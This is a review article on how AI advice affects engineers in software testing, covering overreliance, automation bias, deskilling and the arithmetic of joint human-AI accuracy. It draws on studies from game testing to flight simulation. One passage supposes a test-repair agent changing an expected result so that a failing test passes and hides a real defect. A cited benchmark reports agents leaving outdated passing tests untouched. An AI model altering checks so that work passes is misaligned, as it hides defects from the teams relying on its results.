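# How AI Advice Changes Engineers' Performance: Overreliance, Loss of Skill and Their Measurement in Software Testing

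## AI advice in engineering and software testing: the basic ideas

AI decision support in engineering means using AI systems to recommend a judgement or an action to an engineer, who is free to accept or reject it. Software testing means running a program to check whether it behaves as it should. In this work, the AI may recommend a test to add, a verdict on a failed test or a fix for the code. Testing takes up a large part of engineering effort. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates from 15% to 80% of a project's budget.

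Advice of this kind affects the engineers who receive it as well as the product. They often do better when the advice is right and worse when it is wrong, and they may lose some of their own skill if they stop practicing. Researchers studied these effects in control rooms and aircraft cockpits decades before engineers used language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text and code to generate both) to write tests.

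### Decision support and full automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate all four to different degrees.

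A testing tool might gather the files that changed since last week, find that no existing test runs one of the changed lines, and propose a test for that line. If an engineer then decides whether to add the test, the tool is providing decision support. The process is fully automatic if the tool also adds the test, runs it and releases the software based on the result, without any human involvement.

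Many current tools fall between these two cases. Programmers usually submit work to a shared code base as a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before merging. When an AI system prepares the whole bundle, a person still decides whether to merge it. But the system has already made dozens of smaller choices that a programmer would otherwise have made, such as which inputs to test and which results to expect, and the reviewer can easily approve the bundle without considering any of them.

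### A tester's work, and where AI enters it

For example, an online shop's specification gives 10% off orders of 100 or more, but the programmer wrote the condition as "greater than 100". For an order of exactly 100, the code returns 100 instead of 90. It is correct for every other amount.

Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, treats testing as a form of problem solving, in which testers interpret requirements, infer risks, set goals, pick techniques, build test cases, evaluate results and explain to others what the results mean. For the shop, a tester might proceed like this:

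1. Choose a goal: check that the discount starts at the right amount.
2. Choose inputs. Orders of 50 and 150 would tell the tester little, since the code handles both correctly. Orders of 99, 100 and 101 lie on and around the boundary, where a mistake in the condition would show.
3. State the expected results from the specification: 99, 90 and 90.90.
4. Run the tests. The code returns 99, 100 and 90.90, so the second test fails.
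5. Interpret the failure. Either the code or the test could be at fault. The tester goes back to the specification, reads "100 or more" and concludes that the code is wrong.
6. Report the defect, with the input, the expected price and the actual one.

The third step supplies what testers call a test oracle, which is whatever decides if a program's output is right. In a 1981 passage quoted by the testing consultancy DevelopSense, William Howden described it as an external mechanism for checking output, such as a table, a hand calculation or an informal requirements description. DevelopSense objects that correctness is not absolute. In the shop example, output is correct relative to the specification, and 100 would be the right answer under a different pricing policy. In an automated test, the oracle is usually an assertion, a line that compares the program's output with an expected result.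 It matters that the oracle is external, because anyone who derives the expected price from the faulty code will get 100, and the test will pass.

Two more terms are very common in experiments. A seeded fault is a defect that a researcher puts into the code on purpose, in order to know exactly what there is to find. The wrong condition would be a seeded fault if it had been added for that reason. A false alarm is a signal of a defect where there is none, and somebody has to spend time finding that out. For example, if a tester misread the threshold as 99 and expected an order of 99 to cost 89.10, the test would fail although the code treats that order correctly.

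Language models can now help with all six steps. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers, covers most of these steps in its generative AI curriculum, the *Certified Tester Specialist Level Syllabus* (2025). To help set the goal, a model can look for ambiguities and gaps in the requirements and suggest test objectives. It can also generate test data, set boundary values, generate expected results, turn a description of a test into a script that runs, summarise the results, sort anomalies by severity and priority, and draft the defect report. Some testers use a chatbot for this, while others use tools with a built-in language model. Research on the subject is recent. Of the 130 articles Augusto and colleagues collected, only four were from 2020 to 2022.

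The smallest form of help is a single suggested assertion, such as "the price of an order of 100 should equal 90". The largest is an agent, an AI program that works through a whole task in a loop. It takes an action, reads the outcome and continues until it treats the task as complete. Playwright, a framework for testing web applications, includes three agents. The planner explores the application and writes a test plan in ordinary language, with steps and expected results. The generator turns the plan into test files. The healer takes a failing test, replays the steps that failed, inspects the current page, suggests a patch and reruns the test, repeating until the test passes or the loop reaches a preset limit.

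The healer outputs a passing test or, if its analysis indicates that a function is broken, a skipped one. When a test fails because someone renamed a button, the team wants it repaired. The shop's test, however, fails because of a real defect. If the healer changed the expected price from 90 to 100, the test would pass and hide the defect. Skipping the test would reflect the right diagnosis, but a skipped test no longer fails, so the team would find the defect only if someone read the list of skipped tests.

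Enoiu goes further and describes test agents that observe changes in the software, keep explicit testing goals, delegate tasks to one another and regenerate their tests when their original purpose no longer applies. Engineers then supervise testing more than they do it. Enoiu's paper is conceptual and offers no case studies, but agents already do much everyday testing. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 128,018 active repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of them by February 2026. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that agents' pull requests include tests more often over time.

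Milanese and colleagues also compared 18,375 pull requests in which an agent took part with 95,759 that showed no sign of one, all merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 Java repositories. For changes of equal size within the same repository, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. Pull requests with agents added tests more often (odds ratios of 1.50 to 1.58, where 1 would mean no difference), but modified existing tests less often (0.70 to 0.76) and deleted them less often (0.51 to 0.77). Adding a test is fairly self-contained, whereas changing one requires understanding what it was meant to check. Some of the pull requests without visible traces probably had AI help as well, which weakens the comparison. Counts of merged tests also do not measure how closely anyone read them before merging, which is what matters for the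 effect on the engineer.

### Four outcomes of a piece of advice

Suppose an AI system proposes a test for an order of exactly 100 and gives the expected price. The advice can be right or wrong, and the engineer can accept or reject it.

| | Engineer accepts | Engineer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice: expect 90** | The test fails on the faulty code and exposes the defect | Underreliance: the engineer enters 100 or drops the test, and the defect stays |
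| **Wrong advice: expect 100** | Overreliance: the test passes, and the defect stays | The engineer enters 90, and the test exposes the defect |

Reliance means letting the advice determine one's decision, whether or not the advice is right. It differs from agreement. An engineer who worked out 90 from the specification and then saw the same figure on the screen agreed with the system without relying on it. A colleague who saw 90 and pressed the accept key did rely on it. Both got the same good result, so the finished test alone does not show which of them relied on the system.

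Overreliance is accepting wrong advice when the person could have found the error with reasonable effort. In the shop example, the check takes a few seconds, since the specification contains the words "or more". If the specification had not covered orders of exactly 100, or if the engineer had no access to it, accepting a price of 100 would still have been a mistake, but it would be hard to call it overreliance. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. It gets less attention, although in the table it leaves the shop with the same defect.

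An engineer can also make a mistake when every suggestion they accept is correct. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as adding the test that expects 100. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the AI system proposes tests for orders of 50 and 150, with expected prices of 50 and 135. Both tests are correct and both pass. The engineer concludes that the discount works, and nobody tests an order of 100, which the system left out.

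Engineers who review suggestions one at a time can easily miss omission errors, and agents can make these errors more likely. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study by Shang and colleagues, in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents respond to failures, so a passing test does not prompt them to change it. If the shop had changed its discount policy from "above 100" to "100 or more", the tests for 50 and 150 would have kept passing because neither checks exactly 100.

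Errors of omission and commission can both come from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence. People may do this because it saves effort, because the system has a good track record, or for other reasons. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the "misuse" of automation as overreliance on it, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. These correspond roughly to omission and commission, respectively. For software testing, Enoiu lists twelve kinds of overreliance, from accepting an agent's choice of goal to accepting how it maintains old tests.

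### Joint results, judgement and later ability

People who argue about whether AI helps or harms engineers often have different effects in mind. Some mean joint performance, which is how well the engineer and the AI do together. Others mean the engineer's judgement while using the AI, especially whether he or she still notices wrong advice. Still others mean unassisted performance, which is how well the engineer later works without the AI.

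AI advice can raise an engineer's overall score while worsening their judgement on the cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer working alone states the correct expected result in 80 cases out of 100, and an AI system does so in 90. If the engineer accepts every suggestion, the joint score rises to 90, but the engineer also accepts all ten wrong suggestions. Working alone, the engineer would have got about eight of those ten cases right, assuming that the engineer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The engineer's score on those cases therefore drops from about eight out of ten to zero. An engineer who could always tell which answer to trust would score about 98, because both answers are wrong in only about two cases.

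These figures don't show what the engineer would score alone a year later. The score might still be 80. It might be higher if a year of reading mostly correct tests taught the engineer something, or lower if a year of accepting them replaced practice in working out results. Such a decline is called deskilling, which means losing the ability to do a task unaided because a system does it, or never acquiring that ability. The second part of the definition covers a junior tester who has never had to derive an expected result from a specification and so has no skill to lose. A study that compares scores with and without AI on a single day measures joint performance and cannot show whether deskilling occurs.

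### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The worry about later ability goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over, or call for help, when it goes wrong.

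Taking over from an automated system requires skill, usually more than the ordinary amount because something unusual is probably happening, but skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots the target in both directions. After a long time spent only monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Bainbridge also argued that people retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and that the knowledge needed to invent a strategy for a new situation develops only through use and feedback. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace that experience. She reported some concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to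 have.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention to an automated system for much more than half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who generates the actions, and is "getting no practice in being 'intelligent'".

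This argument has supporting studies, but Bainbridge did not measure the loss of skill over time. Parts of it apply poorly to software. Much of her concern was with emergencies in which operators have seconds or minutes to act, and she thought that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A tester who doubts an assertion can usually stop and look up the specification. Her point that some knowledge grows only through use does apply, since an engineer who accepts an expected price of 90 has not had to work out why it is 90. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. An AI system that gets nearly every expected result right would be such a system. The few errors left for the engineer to catch would tend to be unusual, and the engineer would no longer have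 the routine cases to practise on.

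## What happens to accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong

Most engineers accept some of an AI system's suggestions and reject others. Whether the advice helps them overall depends on how often it is right, and on how much they gain when it is right and lose when it is wrong.

### A formula for joint accuracy

Let r be the share of cases in which the advice is right. Then:

joint accuracy = r × (accuracy when the advice is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when the advice is wrong)

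This is a weighted average, so it holds for any person and any AI system. To find out whether the advice helped, one also needs the person's unaided accuracy on the same cases. Let G be the percentage points the person gains when the advice is right, and L the points the person loses when it is wrong. The advice raises the average if r × G is larger than (1 − r) × L. The two are equal when:

break-even r = L ÷ (G + L)

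For the invented engineer who is right in 80% of cases alone and accepts every suggestion, G is 20, L is 80, and the break-even r is 0.80, again assuming unrelated mistakes. The break-even r equals the engineer's own accuracy because a person who accepts everything is exactly as accurate as the AI. If the engineer still accepts all the right suggestions but spots and corrects half of the wrong ones, L falls to 30 and the break-even r to 0.60, so an AI that is right less often than the engineer could still help.

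### The game-testing experiment

Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025), in *Experiment Report*, measured these quantities in a testing task. They recruited 276 people online to look for defects in 800 video game screenshots, such as missing textures, overlapping buttons or objects passing through walls. About 10% of the screenshots had no defect. Each participant judged 40 screenshots, ten in each of four conditions:

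- unaided
- with "knowledge", meaning design documents and AI-generated explanations of possible defects
- with AI assistance from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that described each screenshot and gave a verdict on its defects
- with both

Participants earned five points for each defect they identified correctly, up to ten per screenshot. On a screenshot without defects, they earned ten points for reporting nothing and none if they reported a defect. Accuracy is the share of available points that participants earned.

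AI assistance raised average accuracy from 41.3% to 62.7%. Knowledge alone raised it only to 43.8%, which could be chance, and both together gave 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the screenshots by the kind of error GPT-4o made:

| GPT-4o's output | Unaided | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded error | 41.3% | 68.0% | +26.7 |
| Defect misjudged (all cases) | 32.2% | 20.3% | −11.9 |
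| Defect misjudged, description right | 37.0% | 51.7% | +14.7 |
| Defect misjudged, description also wrong | 30.6% | 9.8% | −20.8 |

The last two rows appear to be subsets of the second, since the second row equals a mixture of one quarter of the first subset and three quarters of the other. For all misjudged defects, the break-even r is 11.9 ÷ (26.7 + 11.9), or about 0.31. If GPT-4o had made only the worst kind of error, with both the description and the verdict wrong, the break-even r would be about 0.44. The overall accuracy of 62.7% implies that the actual share of screenshots without a recorded error was much higher, between 84% and 89% depending on the mix of errors.

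Participants also made omission errors. When GPT-4o missed a defect, they scored 24.6%, compared with 34.8% unaided. When it reported a defect that did not exist, they scored 26.3%, compared with 27.3% unaided, so the false alarms made little difference.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The participants were mostly young people who play games, and the researchers did not select for professional testing experience. Participants averaged about six minutes for 40 screenshots, or nine seconds each, which left little time to check anything. A professional who can replay the scene might catch more of the AI's errors.

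The conditions also came in a fixed order, apparently with the unaided one first, so participants had already practised when they got AI assistance. Practice may explain part of the gain, but it can't easily explain the loss, since it should have raised accuracy on the misjudged screenshots too.

A more serious problem with the error figures is that each condition apparently had its own 200 screenshots. If so, the unaided figure of 30.6% and the assisted figure of 9.8% come from different images, and some of the gap may reflect how hard those images were. The groups were also small. Given the averages, GPT-4o could have misjudged defects in at most about 22 of the 200 screenshots in the AI condition.

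This matters most for the odd result in the table, where people did better than they did unaided even though the AI's verdict was wrong. Zhang and colleagues think that an accurate description let participants override the verdict. This is plausible because people could compare the description with the picture. But the figure is probably based on five or six screenshots at most. The researchers also note that this kind of error often occurred when a screenshot had more than one possible defect, so people may still have earned some points from an incomplete verdict.

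### How an average gain can hide a loss

Suppose a game has 1,000 defects, the AI misjudges 110 of them, and the accuracies above are the chances of finding a defect. People with AI assistance then find about 605 of the other 890 defects, compared with 368 unaided. They find 22 of the 110 misjudged defects, compared with 35 unaided. The total rises by about 224 defects, so a manager who looks only at the total has good reason to keep the tool.

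But many teams keep a person to catch the AI's mistakes. If the tool files its own reports and the person is the last check on them, that person contributes mostly when the AI is wrong. On the 110 defects the AI misjudged, its advice cut the number of catches by more than a third.

This is harder to see with a better model. GPT-4o is old, and a newer model would probably make fewer errors on such screenshots. With r at 0.99 and the other figures unchanged, even the worst kind of error would lower the average only from 68.0% to 67.4%, but the person would still catch just one in ten of the remaining errors.

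The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. If a mistake that follows wrong advice does k times as much harm as other mistakes, for example because nobody checks the result again before release, the break-even r becomes kL ÷ (G + kL). With k at 10, the game-testing figures give a break-even r of 0.82 for all misjudged defects and 0.89 for the worst kind, so GPT-4o would have been close to doing more harm than good.

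Larger studies outside software testing find similar losses. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. For each question, the study used the most common answer among three people. These groups were right on 62.5% of the questions unaided and 61.7% with three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so the advice hardly changed their overall accuracy. However, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right.

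A second method, in which Google's Gemini split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but cut it from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong. For detailed plans that were unsafe, the groups were right 89.7% of the time unaided, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. The researchers call these comparisons observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

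*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. Its estimates imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered accuracy by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong.

| Task | G (points) | L (points) | Break-even r | Actual r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
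| Game screenshots, all misjudged defects | 26.7 | 11.9 | 0.31 | 0.84 to 0.89 |
| Safety questions, three candidate answers | 7.3 | 16.1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Safety questions, subtasks | 11.5 | 14.4 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Ten pooled datasets | 5.5 | 5.3 | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The average fell only in the second row, which is also the only row where the actual r is below break-even, as the formula requires. The studies provide the sizes of G and L, which differ so much that a team can't use values measured on another task. These values may also change within a team. If people check less carefully as the AI gets better, L grows while r rises.

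Wrong advice does not always lower accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Unaided, people got only 28.4% of these questions right, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

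### Better than the person alone, or better than the AI alone

Zhang and colleagues compared people with AI to people without it, but included no AI-only condition. They do report that GPT-4o detected defects with 97.1% accuracy "under controlled conditions". It is unclear whether that figure came from the same screenshots and scoring. If it did, participants would have scored far higher by copying GPT-4o's verdicts.

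Researchers call it complementarity or synergy when a person and an AI together perform better than either does alone. Outperforming only the person is a weaker result, often called augmentation. A team that must keep a person in charge for legal or safety reasons wants to know whether the AI helps that person. If the team could automate the task instead, it also needs to know whether adding the person improves on the AI alone.

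The difference comes down to how people handle disagreements. With the invented engineer (right in 80 cases out of 100) and AI system (right in 90), both are right in 72 cases, only the AI in 18, only the engineer in eight, and neither in two. If the engineer never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the joint score depends on the 18 and the eight:

- The pair beats the engineer alone if the engineer adopts more right answers among the 18 than wrong answers among the eight.
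- The pair beats the AI alone if the engineer keeps more right answers among the eight than wrong answers among the 18.

The second condition is much harder to meet here, since there are over twice as many chances to reject good advice as to correct bad advice. In the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Measuring these rates requires people to give their own answer before they see the advice. An engineer who behaved like this would keep about six of the eight right answers that the AI contradicts, but also about 12 of the 18 wrong ones. The joint score would be about 84.5, higher than the engineer's alone but lower than the AI's.

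Underreliance can leave a person and an AI together less accurate than the AI alone, even when the person resists wrong advice fairly well. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, suggests that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, underestimate the AI's accuracy and tend to trust human judgement more.

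Considering advice takes time, which can make a user and a system less accurate together than either is alone. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) calculate an example with a system that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time. The user accepts half of the advice, without being able to tell good from bad, and has less time to decide the remaining cases, so accuracy on those drops to 40%. The joint accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40%, or 55%. If the user accepts 70% of the right advice and only 30% of the wrong advice, joint accuracy rises to 66%, which is better than the user alone but still worse than the system alone. The drop to 40% is an assumption, but it may be realistic for a tester close to a release date.

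### The 2024 meta-analysis and later results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known evidence on complementarity. This meta-analysis combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

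The average covers very different results. When the AI was stronger alone, the pair fell short of it (g = −0.54). When the person was stronger alone, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each of these two:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
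| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A person who is usually right also benefits more from keeping their own answer when they disagree with the AI, because they correct more of its errors and reject fewer of its right answers.

The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost accuracy when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). The estimate for creating open-ended content was positive (g = 0.19), although the true effect could be zero. Judging a failed test is a choice between options, while writing a test is closer to creating content. However, only about 10% of the results came from creation tasks, and most of the AI systems were older than today's language models.

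Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) objected in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment had a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

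Their re-analysis found tentative signs of better results with feedback (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). None of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. The objection is still relevant to testing, because a tester who wrongly accepts an expected result may not learn of the mistake until a customer reports it months later, if at all.

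Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their 2024 review for generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and included 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Even so, the 2024 pattern evidently still holds with language models. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this too is only a correlation.

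### Why the missing gains are hard to get

People and AI systems often make different mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Someone who always knew which of the two answers to pick would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But rules that chose between the answers using stated confidence and similar signals did slightly worse on average than always using the better source. In the study by Xu and colleagues, such rules scored 0.4 points higher than the AI alone, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a person should step in.

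Berger, Analytis and their co-authors tried a different arrangement, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. This was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. But it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and when the AI was wrong, the arrangement did 11.9 points worse than ordinary advice. Cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too, and the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

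*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when a person and an AI can succeed as a pair. In the model, each holds pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who weighs all the evidence correctly never does worse than either would alone. But many people treat the AI's opinion as new evidence and count the shared part twice.

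If a person gives the AI's evidence a weight β, where 1 is full weight, a weak enough AI makes them less accurate whenever λ, the overlap between its evidence and theirs, is greater than 1 − β/2. At full weight, this happens when the overlap is more than one half. At full weight and an overlap of 0.9, the AI's evidence must be more than 80% as informative as the person's to improve their accuracy.

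Kong and colleagues applied the model to an existing experiment with multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered 61.2% of the questions correctly alone and 82.4% with AI. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, significantly below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b they reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama's own 78.7%. People gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it warranted. Overlap was low, around 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so the experiment did not test the case in which a redundant AI does harm.

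In software testing, overlap could be much higher. Suppose a tester reads the shop's faulty code, concludes that an order of 100 should cost 100, and then asks an AI system that has read the same code. The AI gives the same answer, and the tester feels more certain, although both answers come from the same wrong line. If the AI had worked only from the specification, it would have answered 90, and the disagreement would have given the tester a reason to look again.

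## Why people accept wrong advice

An engineer can accept a wrong suggestion without being careless. Checking takes time, and most suggestions from a good system are right. Engineers also have other work that needs their attention, an early suggestion can influence their own ideas, and they can trust a system more than its record justifies.

### The cost of a check

Suppose a tester gets an expected result from an AI system and could check it against the specification. On average, the check pays if:

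chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × loss from a missed error > cost of the check

Suppose a missed error adds 10 hours of later work, and a check takes 0.2 hours (12 minutes) and finds half of the errors. If 5% of the advice is wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 hours of later work on average, slightly more than the time it takes. If 2% is wrong, it saves only 0.1 hours, half the time it takes. Checking saves time overall only if the error rate is above 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 4%.

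This helps to separate overreliance from sensible reliance that turned out badly. At an error rate of 2%, a tester who skips this check will accept a wrong result about once in 50 suggestions. Each of these mistakes will look like negligence afterwards, even though skipping the check was reasonable. At 5%, skipping the same check is overreliance. Whether a check is worth doing also depends on how quick it is. If looking up the shop's discount rule takes ten seconds and always reveals the error, it is worth doing even when only one suggestion in 3,000 is wrong.

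Testers rarely know the error rate. The chance of seeing twenty correct suggestions in a row is 67% at an error rate of 2% and 36% at 5%, so a tester with that experience can't tell whether the 12-minute check is worthwhile. Testers who stop checking stop finding errors, which makes the system look better than it is.

The person who checks AI advice may not be the one who bears the loss if it is wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) mathematically models a worker who chooses how much work to hand to an AI system and how carefully to check it. In the paper's illustrative settings, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss. Such a worker may check less than the employer would like, even without bias or misjudgement. In the testing example, if only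 two of the ten hours lost fall on the tester, the check at a 5% error rate saves the tester 0.05 hours but takes 0.2 hours.

### Why checking declines as AI improves

A tester can also choose how long to check. Huang and colleagues assume each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the minute before. One curve they suggest for the share of errors found is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the checking effort and α is the checker's skill. In the table, s is in hours and α is 3.47, so 12 minutes of checking again finds half of the errors. A missed error still loses 10 hours, and each row shows the checking time that saves the most time overall.

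| Advice that is wrong | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Errors missed per 100 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 minutes | 86% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 22 minutes | 71% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 10 minutes | 42% | 2.9 |
| 2% | none | 0% | 2.0 |

As the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the best checking time falls from 34 minutes to 10 and the same number of errors get through, so the whole improvement is in time saved. A better AI system reduces the number of missed errors only once the error rate is below about 2.9%, where checking is no longer worth the time. The exact figures depend on the curve, but with any curve of this general shape, rarer errors justify less checking.

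Huang and colleagues also found that small differences between workers can produce large differences in behaviour. In their model, a worker whose checking skill falls slightly below a threshold may switch from careful checking to none. A better AI system can cause the same switch in some workers and make their results worse from the employer's point of view.

### Experiments on effort and reward

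The effort of checking advice affects how often people accept it when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to find the way out of mazes that each had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right in 80% of the main trials, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants who saw only the suggestion accepted wrong exits more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where checking took less effort.

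In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see the AI's proposed path on the maze, because they could look for where it crossed a wall. When the path also changed colour after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

People also make more mistakes in larger mazes when they do try to check, and some of those mistakes will match the AI's wrong answer, so the effect of maze size doesn't prove that people decided to skip the check. An experiment that varied the reward gives better evidence because it kept the mazes equally hard. Each of 114 people solved some mazes for one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. More pay would not have helped if they had been unable to spot the errors.

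Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, showed that effort can make it rational to accept advice from an AI system that is less accurate than oneself. Let P(AI) and P(person) be the chances that each is right, λ the effort of working out the answer, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. A person who wants the best payoff accepts the advice if:

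P(AI) ≥ P(person) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

If the effort counts as a loss of one unit and the reward and penalty add up to ten, the person should accept advice from a system up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. This margin is zero only if the effort counts as no loss.

They then gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants could accept the AI's label or work out their own. Those on the ordinary pay of six pence per correct answer accepted the AI's label 50.5% of the time. Another group earned three pence per correct answer, plus a three-pence bonus if they had worked it out themselves, and accepted the AI's label 13.0% of the time.

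That drop overstates the change in behaviour, because some participants chose to label a photograph themselves but then entered the AI's label to collect the bonus. Participants also rejected more advice on photographs where the AI was better than people. Overall accuracy was 63.2% with the bonus and 64.3% without it, so accepting less advice did not in itself make people more accurate.

The time and effort that checking takes explain how much people check better than they explain which suggestions people check. People often cannot tell which suggestions are likely to be wrong and so most need checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no significant difference in how people in its ordinary condition checked a language model's right and wrong answers. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, on questions where the AI had low confidence, people adopted 77.0% of its right suggestions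 and 61.0% of its wrong ones.

Some people also dislike having to check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) quotes one user who said that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". For a tester, this is true only if checking a suggested test takes about as long as writing one.

### Monitoring under workload

People who have several tasks at once give less attention to the one a machine is handling. Researchers call this automation complacency, which means monitoring a system poorly because one assumes it is working.

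*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested complacency about automation with a simple flight simulation. Forty people took part in two experiments, each with four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system sometimes failed to correct a malfunction, and participants had to notice and step in.

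The system caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants and alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes for others. Participants with the constant system noticed about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the changing system noticed about four fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed nearly all of the missed malfunctions with either system. They could therefore spot these malfunctions, but looked at the gauges too rarely when they had other work to do.

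In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, some with gauges alone and some with a computer that also announced events and recommended responses. They told the students that the gauges were always right but that the computer might not be. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. These missed events were omission errors. Students with the computer also made commission errors, following about 65% of its wrong recommendations even though the gauges contradicted them.

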